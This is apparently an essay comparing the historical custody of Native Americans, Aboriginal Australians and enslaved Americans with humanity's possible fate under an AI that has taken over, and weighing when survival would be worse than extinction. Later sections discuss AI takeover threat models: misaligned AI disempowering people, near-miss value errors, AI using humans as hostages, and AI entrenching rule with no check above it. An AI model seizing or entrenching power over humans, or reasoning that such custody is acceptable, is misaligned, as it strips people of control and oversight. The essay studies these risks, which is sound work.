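In 1831 the Cherokee Nation asked the U.S. Supreme Court to stop Georgia from imposing its laws on Cherokee land. The opinion in *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* called tribes "domestic dependent nations" and said their relation to the United States resembled "that of a ward to his guardian". It said the tribes relied on the government's kindness and power. A year later the Court ruled in another case that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but Georgia ignored the ruling. In 1838 soldiers drove most of the Cherokee west, and thousands died.

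The Navajo went through something close to the managed reserve. *African and Native American foodways and resilience* describes how the army destroyed their fields, peach orchards and flocks in 1864, marched them to less fertile land in New Mexico and fed them rations of flour and lard. Four years later their leaders negotiated a treaty that let them return to part of their homeland.

Later policy aimed to improve Native Americans by making them self-sufficient farmers and citizens. Under the Dawes Act of 1887, officials divided communal reservation land into individual plots of 40 to 160 acres. About 80% of recipients did not choose their own plots. By 1934, when Congress ended the policy, Native Americans had lost 86 million acres, about two thirds of what they had held in 1887.

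Miller, Shane and Snipp (2024), in *The Impact of United States Assimilation and Allotment Policy*, measured how this policy affected survival. They used the 1910 census to compare child deaths among women of the same tribe who had received plots at different ages, since those who received them younger had lived under the policy for longer. They adjusted for the women's current age. In the working paper, they estimated that the policy raised child mortality by a little under 20%. The estimate was just over 15% in the version published in 2025, according to the Stanford Department of Sociology. A second comparison, of how much each birth cohort shrank between 1900 and 1910, suggests that allotment raised mortality up to age 25 by about a third. That estimate would be too high if people with plots were more likely to stop identifying as Native American.

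Guardianship also brought some benefits. Hacker and Haines (2006), in *American Indian Mortality in the Late Nineteenth Century*, found lower child mortality where people could speak English and higher mortality where they had individual plots of land. They estimated that the combined effect was to lower mortality by 4%, which they called very modest compared with the economic and cultural costs.

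Some of that harm fell on families. The government ran or supported boarding schools for Native children from 1819 to the 1970s, and many of the schools punished children for speaking their own languages. *Because its power remains naturalized* reports that by the 1970s, schools and adoption agencies had separated up to a third of Native children from their parents.

### What self-government changed

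Kalt, an economist at the Harvard Project on American Indian Economic Development, calls self-government the only policy that has ever worked for Native Americans (*American Indian Self-Determination Through Self-Governance*, 2022). A 1975 law let tribes run federal programmes, but under federal rules and with shrinking budgets, and reservation incomes fell during the 1980s. Laws passed in 1988 and 1994 let tribes set their own priorities. After 1989, real income per person on reservations rose by 61%, compared with 17% for the average American, and the share of families with children in poverty fell from 47.3% to 23.5%.

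Casinos are the obvious rival explanation, because Congress opened the way for tribal gambling at almost the same time. Kalt replies that in 1999, 47% of Native Americans on reservations lived where the tribe had no casino, and that incomes rose there too. Akee, Moreno and Medford weaken this reply in *Social and Economic Changes in American Indian Reservations* (2025), also written for the Harvard Project. They no longer distinguish sharply between tribes with and without casinos, because nearly every tribe gains something from the industry through jobs, contracts or shared revenue.

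The timing of income growth also fits Kalt's argument poorly. Akee and colleagues find that income per person on reservations, excluding the Navajo, rose by 30% in the 1990s, when casinos were spreading. It rose by 8% in the 2000s and 12% in the 2010s, when it grew more slowly than in the country as a whole. Tribes across the lower 48 states gained self-government at about the same time, so no similar group stayed under the old rules to compare them with. Alaska is a partial comparison, with less self-government and much less growth, but its economy and geography are very different.

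Self-government probably helped, though nobody can say how much. Kalt says it helps because tribal officials answer to the people they serve and know what those people need. A superintelligence might know people's needs better than any federal agency did, so part of this advantage could disappear under an AI. The rest would remain if people work harder at plans they made themselves.

Tribes now live in something like the self-governing Earth, with their own courts, police and taxes under a stronger government. Congress could still take these powers back, so tribes are still subject to domination in Pettit's sense. But few would deny that their situation has changed in important ways since the years of rations and boarding schools.

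### Suicide and community control in British Columbia

The most striking numbers on local control come from a study of all 196 First Nations communities, or bands, in British Columbia, Chandler and Lalonde's *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (1998). Chandler and Lalonde began with individual teenagers. Most can explain why they are still the same person after great changes in their lives, but 84% of about 50 suicidal teenagers could not. Chandler and Lalonde reasoned that people take less care of a future that does not seem to be theirs, and that a whole community might also stop seeing the future as its own.

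Researchers compared coroners' records from 1987 to 1992 with six signs that a community was rebuilding its culture or taking back control of its affairs. The suicide rate among Native people aged 15 to 24 was 108 per 100,000 a year, compared with 24 for all young people in the province.

| Sign of community control | Youth suicides per 100,000 a year where present | Where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-government | 18.2 | 121.0 |
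| Control of schooling | 71.1 | 116.2 |
| Early land claims | 86.8 | 147.3 |
| Control of health services | 89.0 | 125.1 |
| Control of police and fire services | 99.0 | 123.7 |
| Cultural facilities | 99.4 | 128.7 |

Communities with none of the six signs had a youth suicide rate of 137.5, and those with all six had no youth suicides. In *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada's First Nations*, Chandler and Lalonde report the same pattern for 1993 to 2000, with two more signs included. Poverty explained little of it, since the correlation between suicide and their rough index of economic status was only 0.11.

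The numbers behind these rates are small. The self-governing communities had 2,201 young people, so a rate of 18.2 over five years amounts to two deaths. At the average rate for Native youth, there would have been about 12. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap if each death was independent, but suicides often cluster.

Another well-known finding, that 111 of the communities had no youth suicides, is weaker evidence of real differences between communities than it seems. There were 97 deaths, or about one for every two communities. If all the communities had been the same size and faced the same risk, chance alone would have left about 61% without a death, and the actual share was 57%. The same caution applies to Statistics Canada's *National Household Survey* figures for 2011 to 2016, in which just over 60% of First Nations bands had no suicides. Chandler and Lalonde's second period provides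 better evidence, because communities that had high or low rates in the first period generally had them again.

Even if the difference is real, control may not have caused it. Communities with less despair and better leaders may be better at winning self-government, and Chandler and Lalonde accept that some unknown third factor could cause both. Self-government also never appeared without other signs, so nobody can isolate its effect. *Cultural continuity, traditional Indigenous language, and diabetes in Alberta First Nations* (Oster, Grier and colleagues, 2014) adds that the six signs may measure political autonomy as much as culture. Its study of 31 communities found that diabetes was less common where more people knew their traditional language, even after adjusting for economic conditions.

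The difference between autonomy and culture matters a great deal under AI custody, because an AI could let people keep their languages and ceremonies while giving up almost nothing. If real authority over land and law is what protects people, preserving their culture would do much less for them.

### Aboriginal Australians under protection

Australian governments called a system of nearly complete control "protection". An 1869 law in Victoria let a board decide where Aboriginal people lived, what work they did and who looked after their children. Queensland passed a similar law in 1897, and in 1905 Western Australia made its Chief Protector the legal guardian of every Aboriginal child under 16. Queensland officials also held many Aboriginal workers' wages and often never paid them. In 2019 the state agreed to pay 190 million Australian dollars to settle the workers' claims.

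A national inquiry estimated in 1997 that officials had taken between one in ten and one in three Indigenous children from their families between about 1910 and 1970. A government study in 2018 found that survivors of these removals were about three times as likely as other Indigenous people of similar age to have been in prison in the previous five years. Officials did not choose families at random, so the removals may not explain the whole difference.

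Coranderrk, a settlement near Melbourne, shows that people who manage their own affairs and argue their case well can still lose the self-rule a government has permitted them. Aboriginal families founded it in 1863 and built a successful farm that grew prize-winning hops. When the board that oversaw the settlement tried to close it, residents walked to the city to lobby ministers, sent petitions and won a public inquiry. Then an 1886 law forced most younger residents of mixed ancestry to leave, which deprived the farm of its workers, and the government closed the settlement in 1924.

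Culture alone may not protect young people either. *Protective Factors against Self-Harm and Suicidality among Australian Indigenous Adolescents* found, to its authors' surprise, that young people whose parents thought they valued their cultural identity were no safer from self-harm or suicide. The study measured parents' impressions of individual children, while the Canadian results concern a community's control over its schools or land, so the two don't directly contradict each other.

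### Enslaved people in the Americas

Slavery was the harshest of the three cases, and survival under it varied widely. Slave traders landed about a million Africans in Jamaica, but only some 310,000 enslaved people lived there when Britain's abolition took effect in 1834. Traders brought fewer than 400,000 directly to mainland North America, where the enslaved population grew to almost four million by 1860. Sugar work and tropical disease killed many in Jamaica, and planters could buy replacements as long as the slave trade lasted. The economic historian Richard Steckel estimated that even in the United States, about 350 of every 1,000 enslaved babies died in their first year, roughly twice the rate in the whole population.

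Enslaved people kept families together where they could, although owners sold spouses and children apart. After emancipation, many spent years searching for lost relatives through newspaper advertisements. About 80% of Black Americans could not read or write in 1870, largely because Southern states had outlawed or discouraged teaching them. By 1900 illiteracy had fallen to about 45%, contradicting slaveholders' claims that enslaved people lacked the ability to learn.

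### Did they think survival was worth having?

People who lived in subjection were best placed to compare it with death, and their words and actions sometimes conflicted. Harriet Jacobs, who escaped from slavery in North Carolina, wrote in 1861 that she had sometimes wished her son would die in infancy. Yet she prayed for his life when he fell dangerously ill, a moment of which she wrote, "Death is better than slavery." She later hid in a crawl space for almost seven years, close enough to hear her children.

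Margaret Garner fled slavery in Kentucky with her family in 1856. When slave catchers surrounded them in Ohio, she killed her two-year-old daughter to keep her from being returned to slavery. Other captives jumped from slave ships, and some enslaved women used plants to prevent or end pregnancies. These choices show that some people thought a life in slavery was worse than no life, at least for someone they loved.

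Most people went on living, even in groups with very high suicide rates. Chandler and Lalonde report a rate of 45 per 100,000 a year for all Native people in British Columbia. At that rate, about 3% of people would die by suicide over 70 years. But going on living is weak evidence that a life is good, because people also fear death, believe that suicide is a sin or stay alive for those who need them. Births are weaker evidence still, since many enslaved women had little say over whether they became pregnant.

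We may learn more from people's efforts to pass on a way of life. Parents who taught a forbidden language took risks so that their people, and not only their children, would continue. *Centering Indigenous knowledge in suicide prevention* quotes an Australian Elder who speaks of a "cultural obligation to teach our young". Leaders in the study by Oster and colleagues wanted more than survival under government care. One said that dependency had "been created" and that they were trying to get away from it.

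Few of those who resisted sought the end of their own people as a way out. The residents of Coranderrk and the Cherokee lawyers fought for better terms, and people who revolted risked death for a chance of freedom. This record is biased because it comes mostly from survivors and their descendants, who would not exist if their people had died out. Still, it would be strange to tell those descendants that their ancestors' survival was as bad as extinction.

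### Why survival had option value

Survival kept open possibilities that extinction would have closed, because descendants could later recover some of what their people had lost. The 1900 census counted about 237,000 Native Americans. Today more than 9.7 million people in the United States identify as American Indian or Alaska Native, according to *Telling our history*, a 2026 paper, though part of that rise comes from changes in how people describe themselves. Aboriginal Australians regained land through strikes and court cases. The Wampanoag of Massachusetts had no fluent speakers of their language for more than a century, but since the 1990s they have revived it from old documents, and some children now grow up speaking it.

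A small model shows how much depends on the chance of release. Let c be the value of a century in custody and g the value of a century after people regain control. Suppose custody lasts three centuries. After that, people control their own affairs for ten centuries with probability r, and otherwise remain in custody for those ten. The total expected value is

3c + 10[rg + (1 − r)c].

With invented values of −1 for c and 10 for g, this equals 110r − 13. Survival is then worthwhile if the chance of release is above about 12%, even though every century in custody is bad. If release is impossible, the total is −13 because nothing offsets the bad years.

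Custody that could never end would therefore have none of the value of possible release. Survival could still be worthwhile, but only if the lives themselves were, as they well might be on the comfortable Earth. Every custodian in these historical cases was a government that could lose a war, change its mind or face a new generation of voters. An AI that had locked in its rule might never do any of these, so history is a poor guide here.

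Even then, survival could preserve some option value. People in custody could not be certain that it was permanent, and a small chance of release over a very long future might count for a lot. They might also be able to choose extinction later by having no more children, whereas extinction could not be undone. An AI that bred humans whether or not they wanted children would remove that choice too.

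The people in the historical record also had hope. Enslaved Americans sang about deliverance and told their children that freedom would come. If everyone in AI custody knew that freedom could never come, daily life might feel worse, so c itself could be lower than these histories suggest.

### Rulers who do not need their people

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that Western states have treated people well for the past 200 or 300 years largely because they needed them. In his account, countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had stronger armies and economies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says, and AI that can do all the work and fighting would remove that protection.

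Duvenaud expects the danger to grow slowly. People might live in luxury apartments for a long time while the machine economy expanded. Once land or energy became scarce, others might see an acre kept for a few humans as criminally decadent when the same resources could run millions of digital minds. If everyone lived on a fixed payment from the state, each group would also gain by arguing that another deserved less. He grants that keeping humans alive might still take few resources and that he has no decisive argument that they would lose their share.

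States that live on oil revenue are a partial test, because their rulers can pay for an army and a bureaucracy without taxing most people's work. Their records vary widely. Kuwait gives its citizens free health care and schooling, charges no personal income tax and employs most working citizens in the public sector, but its emir dissolved parliament in 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution. In Equatorial Guinea, where the same president has ruled since 1979, about three quarters of the people were below the national poverty line in 2006, after a decade of booming oil income. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remains one.

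Researchers disagree about whether oil generally makes governments less democratic. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that, across countries, oil was linked to less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that oil did not generally cause dictatorship. At most, a ruler's independence from people's labour makes bad treatment easier but not inevitable, and the institutions in place before the oil money arrives seem to matter.

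People can also be treated badly because someone needs them. Slaveholders depended completely on enslaved workers. Migrants do most of Kuwait's private-sector work, yet they have far fewer rights than citizens, whose labour the state could mostly do without. Being useful protects people when they can withhold their work or take it elsewhere. Union leaders learned this in the American Civil War, when about 180,000 Black men, many straight from slavery, joined the Union army and so gained a strong claim to citizenship.

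Duvenaud's examples of lost power are milder than his conclusion. The English aristocracy owned the land but missed most of the wealth of the Industrial Revolution, and kings who once held absolute power became figureheads. He takes this as a warning that owners can lose control of an economy they do not run. But most British dukes and monarchs went on living very comfortably. Laws and public affection protected them, and the new rulers were people much like them.

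### Would an AI have the conquerors' motives?

Nesov argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that the history of conquest is as misleading an analogy as factory farming, because conquerors also mistreated others to extract something from them. A mature superintelligence might instead treat humans as people would treat an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses if protecting it took few resources and posed no risk.

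This argument works well for slavery, since nobody would ship humans across an ocean to cut sugar cane if machines cut it better. It works less well for the Cherokee and the Dawes Act, because American settlers mostly wanted Native land and had much less use for Native labour. An AI would have a use for matter and energy, and Earth would at first be the nearest supply. Nesov accepts that the AI's goal of preserving humanity would have to take effect before it had used up the planet, and suggests that digitising everyone and rebuilding them later might take the fewest resources.

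A reader of the essay objected that an AI would not necessarily spare humanity just because doing so took few of its resources, and borrowed a comparison from Yudkowsky. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving enough light for Earth would mean giving up about the same fraction of the Sun's energy as $90 is of a $200 billion fortune, and billionaires do not give $90 to everyone who would like it. Another reader replied that people do devote some resources to endangered species and historic objects, and that a similar share of an AI's resources would be enough to keep humanity alive. The first reader accepted this but added that humans would not get to choose how they lived. The Navajo likewise did not get to choose their rations of flour and lard.

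In other respects, conquered peoples were better placed than humans under a superintelligence would be. They had allies among their rulers, including British abolitionists and the more than 90% of Australian voters who approved constitutional changes concerning Aboriginal people in 1967. Kalt and the sociologist Stephen Cornell trace American self-determination policy partly to Native Americans' own demands, which succeeded because officials could be embarrassed and voted out. Conquered peoples could also learn whatever their rulers knew. Frederick Douglass taught himself to write and became one of the most famous speakers in the United States, but humans might never match a superintelligence however much they studied.

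Shared biology also helped conquered peoples. Rulers and ruled could fall in love, have children together, suffer from the same diseases and fear death. This did not prevent atrocities, but it made it hard for either side to deny forever that the other had feelings. An AI trained on human writing might understand those feelings perfectly without having any of its own.

The most useful lesson may be that an agreement made while the weaker side can still bargain can keep some value long afterward. Many Native nations signed treaties while they could still fight or side with a rival power, and the United States broke most of them. But in 2020 the Supreme Court held that land promised to the Creek Nation in the 1830s was still a reservation, because Congress had never clearly said otherwise. The promise kept its value because American courts could rule against their own government. An AI with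 all the decisive power would have no court above it unless it chose to obey one.

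## When would survival be worse than extinction?

A life is worse than no life at all if the bad in it as a whole outweighs the good for the person living it. Margaret Garner believed her daughter's life in slavery would be like that. One terrible year does not make a life that bad if there are enough good years. Similarly, a few wretched people among billions who live well would not make AI custody worse than extinction, unless suffering counts for much more than happiness. But Sotala and Gloor, in a 2017 paper on superintelligence, suggest that civilisations can meet fates worse than extinction, just as individuals can meet fates worse than death. For example, most people might survive but suffer enormously for most of their lives.

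### How health economists measure states worse than death

Health services have to compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve it, so health economists put numbers on quality of life. Many use the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each has five levels of severity, so the questionnaire can describe 3,125 states of health. Researchers score each state on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0.

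The scores come from a method called time trade-off. An interviewer asks someone to imagine ten years in a certain state, then looks for the number of healthy years the person considers just as good. In an example from *A threshold explanation for the lack of variation* (Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier, 2022), a person is indifferent between ten years with chronic back pain and six healthy years, and so values the state at 6/10, or 0.6.

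This question cannot produce a score below zero, because nobody can live a negative number of years. Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues (2013), in *Time trade-off*, describe an older solution for people who would rather die at once than spend ten years in a state. Interviewers asked them to compare immediate death with a mixture of y years in that state and 10 − y healthy years. If the two seem equally good, the state scores

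−(10 − y) / y.

Someone who would accept at most five years in the state in return for five years of health gives it a score of −1. Someone who would accept at most three months in it in return for nine years and nine months of health gives it −39. Using smaller units of time could push the score towards minus infinity, so researchers often rescale negative scores. One common formula turns −39 into −0.975.

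Newer surveys use a version described in *Introducing the composite time trade-off*. It adds healthy years to the time in the bad state, which gives people more time to trade away. The lowest possible score is −1, which means someone would give up all the added years to avoid the state. A state that scores −1 can therefore be somewhat worse than death or unimaginably worse.

*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) used this method in interviews with 1,200 adults. The worst state scored −0.567, according to ISPOR's *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, close to the −0.594 that researchers found in the 1990s. A year in that state cancels out a little over half a year of full health. Pain still lowers the scores most, according to the Office of Health Economics' *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*. A capable AI could presumably treat pain if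 it chose to.

### Would these people rather be dead?

The scores depend heavily on who answers and how the interviewer asks. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) applied the new UK scale to a 2017 survey of adults in private homes and found that 1.2% scored below zero, compared with 0.7% on an earlier scale for England. That earlier scale, from *Valuing health-related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017), rates about 5% of all possible states as worse than dead, compared with over a third on the 1990s scale. In *Does context matter?*, a 2025 experiment, the share of states rated worse than dead in the UK rose from 12.2% to 24.6% when researchers described a patient with three months to live and little support.

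Beliefs about death also affect the answers. *Euthanasia, religiosity and the valuation of health states* (Barry, Hobbins and colleagues, 2018) found that, among 160 people questioned in Ireland, those who supported euthanasia were more willing to rate a state worse than dead. Some researchers doubted that negative answers meant much, because the average negative score hardly fell as states became more severe. Individual people's scores did fall with severity. Roudijk and colleagues found that the average held up because more people rated the worse states below zero, and these additional people gave scores just under zero. Of the 983 Dutch people in the data, 382 rated none of their ten states worse than dead.

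A more basic objection comes from people who live in these states. Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues (2018), in *People in states worse than dead*, surveyed 6,611 Swedes aged 65 or over and found 115 whose health scored below zero on the older UK scale. About 45% of them described themselves as happy or fairly happy, and fewer than 15% were very dissatisfied with life. People often adapt to poor health in ways that healthy people fail to imagine. Outsiders therefore have reason to be careful about declaring a life in custody worse than death, although adaptation can also mean that someone has stopped hoping for more.

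We can't tell from these numbers how bad custody could get, because the questionnaire covers illness, not captivity or torture, and interviewers usually ask about spending ten years in a health state. Attema and colleagues mention states that people value only up to a maximum endurable time, and custody with life extension might last more than a thousand years.

### By-products and copies

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) distinguishes suffering that is a by-product of some other aim from suffering that an agent wants to cause. Custody that made one generation of people on Earth miserable would be worse for them than extinction, even though it would not amount to an s-risk.

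Research could also cause suffering as a by-product. An advanced AI might run many simulations of minds to study human psychology or to predict what other agents will do. If the simulations were conscious, the AI could put copies of the same person through thousands of variations of the same ordeal. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), warn that an AI with no concern for suffering would create suffering minds for even the slightest benefit to its goals. But the simulations might soon stop being useful, because a superintelligence would probably learn most of what people could teach it fairly quickly. It might also predict their behaviour without simulating them in enough detail to produce feelings.

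The suffering of digital copies of people is also a weaker argument against survival than it seems, because an AI could scan people's brains, kill them and run the copies anyway. The copies would then suffer in both outcomes, as would the AI's own worker minds. Only suffering that depends on humans staying alive makes custody worse than extinction by AI.

### Near misses

An AI that cares about people in slightly the wrong way could be more dangerous to them than an indifferent one. Brian Tomasik, who writes on the website Reducing Suffering, calls this a near miss. In one of his examples, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates beings with severe mental illness. In another, the AI has a perfect description of human values, but a sign error leads it to make everything as bad as possible. Tomasik calls this a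 toy example and hopes it is unrealistic, but people have made similar mistakes. In 2016 an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign mistakenly called a hackers' email "legitimate" instead of "illegitimate", which did more harm than gibberish would have.

An AI whose values are almost right could also harm the humans in its custody. For example, if it measured welfare by length of life, it might keep people alive in pain for centuries and treat their wish to die as a symptom of illness.

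If Tomasik is right, the danger first rises and then falls as developers get better at giving AI human values, because an AI built with no such effort ignores people and a perfectly aligned one serves them. He is unsure whether near misses are worse overall than complete failures, because an AI that roughly shares human values might at least avoid torture, while an indifferent one would have no inhibition against it.

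Yudkowsky, in *Hyperexistential separation*, proposes keeping AI designs far from this kind of error. An AI whose goals contain everything people value also has the information needed to work out what they dread most. He therefore recommends that early systems do limited tasks without any detailed account of what people consider worse than death. He also suggests that such outcomes are rare, because most simple goals would lead an AI to kill everyone and only a few would lead to something worse.

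Training might make an AI more likely to have goals about humans, since humans feature so heavily in it. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), suggests that a misaligned AI could end up with specific wishes about humans, such as killing them or altering them against their will. He thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the humans now alive. In notes that he calls low-effort and very speculative, he guesses that such motives contribute an 8% chance of many deaths after a takeover and a 4% chance of extinction. He counts drastic changes to a person without consent as death, so these figures include some people whose bodies would survive. He thinks these motives could produce a future somewhat worse than nothing, but probably much less bad than one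 in which an AI had set out to maximise suffering.

### Threats and cruelty

When two powerful agents are in conflict and only one is compassionate, the other can also threaten to cause suffering unless it gets its way. Humans would be useful hostages only if somebody powerful cared about them. Greenblatt thinks an AI might keep humans alive because others, such as aliens it meets, would reward it for doing so. Their concern for humans would also give a hostile agent a reason to threaten humans. He finds it unclear why anyone would bother with one powerless group of humans, but thinks such threats would probably lead to outcomes worse than death.

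A threat directly causes suffering only if the other side refuses to give in and the agent carries it out, perhaps so that others will believe its next threat. *Hyperexistential separation* considers protecting an AI with a decoy, by making it hate, above all else, a piece of paper with a certain code written on it. Anyone who wanted to extort the AI would then threaten to write the code. But the AI might realise that nobody would write the code if it stopped caring, and then leave that hatred out of its successors' goals. The danger from threats depends on several AIs sharing power or on contact with aliens, because an AI that ruled alone would have nobody to bargain with.

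Baumann also lists sadism, hatred of other groups, vengeance and malevolent leaders as causes of deliberate suffering. A dictator's rule through an obedient AI would not be AI custody, but custody could begin if the dictator died and the AI kept enforcing the same orders. Even ordinary punishment could become monstrous, since a life sentence would last 1,400 years on average with the medicine Bostrom imagines. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that AI aligned with today's flawed values could lock them in. Tomasik's example is the religious belief that eternal torment is just, which many people have held for thousands of years.

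No single route to terrible custody seems likely. Althaus and Gloor warn against dismissing such routes one by one, because only one of them has to happen. If four independent routes each had a hypothetical 1% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 3.9%. There is little evidence for estimating the real chances. Baumann regards his scenarios as informed guesses and thinks that unknown dangers might account for most of the risk.

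### The break-even rule

Suppose that custody is terrible with probability p and good otherwise. A good life counts as 1, no life as 0 and a terrible life as −k, so k is how many times as bad a terrible life is as a good one is good. Custody is worth (1 − p) − pk per person on average, and it beats extinction when

p < 1 / (1 + k).

If k is 10, custody is better as long as the chance of the terrible outcome is below 9%. If k is 100, that chance must be below 1%.

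The health scores give very different values of k. The worst state on the current UK scale implies a k of about 0.57 and a threshold of 64%. The person who would accept only three months in a state to gain nearly ten healthy years has a k of 39 and a threshold of 2.5%. Rescaling that answer to −0.975 raises the threshold to 51%. The rescaling looks like a statistical convenience, but it could reverse the conclusion about custody.

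Moral views also affect k, so two people could agree exactly on what a torture victim feels and still disagree about k. Althaus and Gloor call the amount of happiness needed to counterbalance a given amount of suffering the "normative exchange rate".

The simple rule assumes that the same number of people would live for the same length of time in both versions of custody. Otherwise, the threshold becomes 1 / (1 + kM), where M is the total years of life in the terrible version divided by the total in the good one.

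| Terrible custody compared with good custody | M | Threshold if k = 10 | Threshold if k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same population and duration | 1 | 9% | 1% |
| A thousandth of the population | 0.001 | 99% | 91% |
| A thousand suffering copies of each person | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| Ends after 100 years instead of a million | 0.0001 | 99.9% | 99% |

Brief experiments on a small group of captives would be horrifying, but by this calculation they would seldom outweigh a reasonable chance that everyone else lives well. Large numbers of copies could make even a tiny risk decisive, unless the AI would have made them even if humanity had gone extinct. Nobody can estimate p precisely enough to tell 0.01% from 0.001%, so someone who takes the copies seriously cannot reliably apply the rule.

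The arithmetic also offsets one person's agony with another's happiness. In the second row, a 10% chance that eight billion people live well outweighs a 90% risk that eight million live in torment. Many people would refuse to accept that risk on the victims' behalf.

### Views that give suffering more weight

Negative utilitarians think reducing suffering matters more than creating happiness. A moderate version of the view only raises k. The strict version gives happiness no weight, so a life is worth at most zero, and any suffering in it makes it worth less. People on the comfortable Earth would still quarrel, grieve and get hurt, perhaps for a billion years, and extinction would prevent all of this. Strict negative utilitarians therefore have to prefer a painless extinction to even the most comfortable custody, and also to a happy future that humans direct.

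The philosopher R. N. Smart turned this implication into an objection in 1958. If a ruler had a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly, strict negative utilitarianism would require the ruler to use it. Its defenders can reply that any real attempt would cause terror and war, but then killing everyone would be wrong only because of its side effects. Critics also point out that people willingly accept pain for things they love, such as climbing mountains or having children. A negative utilitarian could answer that these people are choosing for themselves, and that apparent pleasures often relieve boredom or longing.

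A compromise view holds that happiness can outweigh ordinary pain but not the most extreme suffering. Someone with this view can approve of comfortable custody only if extreme suffering is impossible, since any chance of it would outweigh all the good lives. The view also needs a sharp line between the two kinds of suffering. A minute of agony just above the line would be worse than a million years of agony just below it, which is hard to believe.

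In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), the philosopher David Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. Not creating a person therefore has the benefit of preventing pain, and the missing pleasure is not bad because nobody is deprived of it. It follows that even a blissful life whose only pain is a single pinprick would have been better never started. Benatar accepts this conclusion and thinks it would be better if humanity died out.

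But he distinguishes lives not worth starting from lives not worth continuing, and he regards death as a harm to the person who dies. His argument therefore doesn't support an AI killing everyone. It fits better with custody in which the present generation live out their lives and have no children.

Benatar holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to benefit from it, but that the absence of pleasure is not bad if nobody exists to miss it. Critics ask how the absence of pain can be good for nobody if the absence of pleasure has to be bad for somebody. Benatar replies that this asymmetry explains why people have a duty to avoid creating miserable lives but no duty to create happy ones. Another explanation is that duties not to harm are stronger than duties to benefit, which does not imply that every birth is a misfortune.

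In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) relies on the ethics of risk instead of a general theory. A driver may speed a little to get an injured person to hospital, even though this slightly endangers pedestrians, but should not endanger them just to intensify someone else's pleasure. Knutsson thinks that creating extra happy people is like the second case, because a lifeless planet is not a disaster for anyone. Most victims of a terrible future would also be different people from those who would have flourished in a good one, so they would never have had a chance to benefit.

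This objection is strongest for later generations. People alive at the takeover would themselves have both the chance of good custody and the risk of bad custody, and if AI killed them instead, Knutsson's approach would treat their deaths as billions of personal disasters. His argument also seems to count against having children today, since any child might suffer terribly and none has consented. Anyone who thinks parents may take that risk needs to explain why a civilisation may not, perhaps because parents can protect their children and people in custody could not.

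### Could the survivors leave?

A right to die would change the calculation more than any plausible adjustment to k. If a good life in custody lasts 1,400 years, and anyone whose life becomes terrible can end it painlessly within a year, M is 1/1,400. With k at 100, the highest acceptable chance of terrible custody then rises from 1% to 93%.

A right not to have children would limit the harm to later generations. Greenblatt does not count it as extinction if humans make an informed decision to stop existing when they could have continued. For Benatar, an AI that respected this choice would be far better than one that bred humans to preserve the species.

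These rights would not help everyone. Young children could not use a right to die, and many adults would not want to. In the Irish survey, 75% of people supported euthanasia for a patient with a painful incurable disease who asked for it, but support was much lower among those who attended religious services weekly. An AI might also have altered people to want to keep living however bad their lives were.

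The AI would have the most reason to stop people from dying in the worst cases. If it let them die, an AI that experimented on people would lose its subjects, and one that used them for extortion would lose its hostages. An AI that confused long life with welfare would think it was saving people by keeping them alive. A person's death would also leave any copies of them in custody. The two rights would therefore mainly protect people from an AI that neglected or misunderstood them but had no strong reason to keep them.

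Anyone who can still shape an AI's goals might therefore do more good by making it averse to keeping people alive against their will than by giving it the goal of human survival. An AI with only the survival goal could meet it while keeping people in agony. But Tomasik is unsure whether developers should give an AI a concern for suffering at all, because an error could make it seek to cause suffering instead.

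## How much depends on whether the AI is benevolent?

A benevolent AI would devote itself to human welfare, while a misaligned AI that cared only slightly about people would mostly pursue other goals. Daily life might be much the same under either, with good health, plenty of everything and no way to remove the AI from power.

The two could still differ in the share of resources humans get, whether humans consented, whether anyone can undo the arrangement, whose idea of the good the AI follows, and how secure people are. Goodwill helps with some of these much more than others.

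### Whose idea of the good?

A devoted AI still needs some idea of what is good for people. In Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, robots take away humans' liberty by protecting them from every danger and discomfort. Yudkowsky uses the story to warn against giving an AI a short list of moral principles, because the AI would neglect whatever the list left out.

Yudkowsky's alternative, set out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), is to have the AI work out what humanity would want. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision, while giving him box B would respect his volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", had become more like the people they wish they were, and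 had grown up further together. The AI would act on these wishes where they agreed with one another.

Agreement would depend on how strong and settled people's wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong and settled wish of 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and if people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would stop rather than guess. Yudkowsky soon came to see the rules for weighing wishes as optional, because the procedure only has to determine what should come next. Humanity might want a constitution, a different AI or no ruling AI at all.

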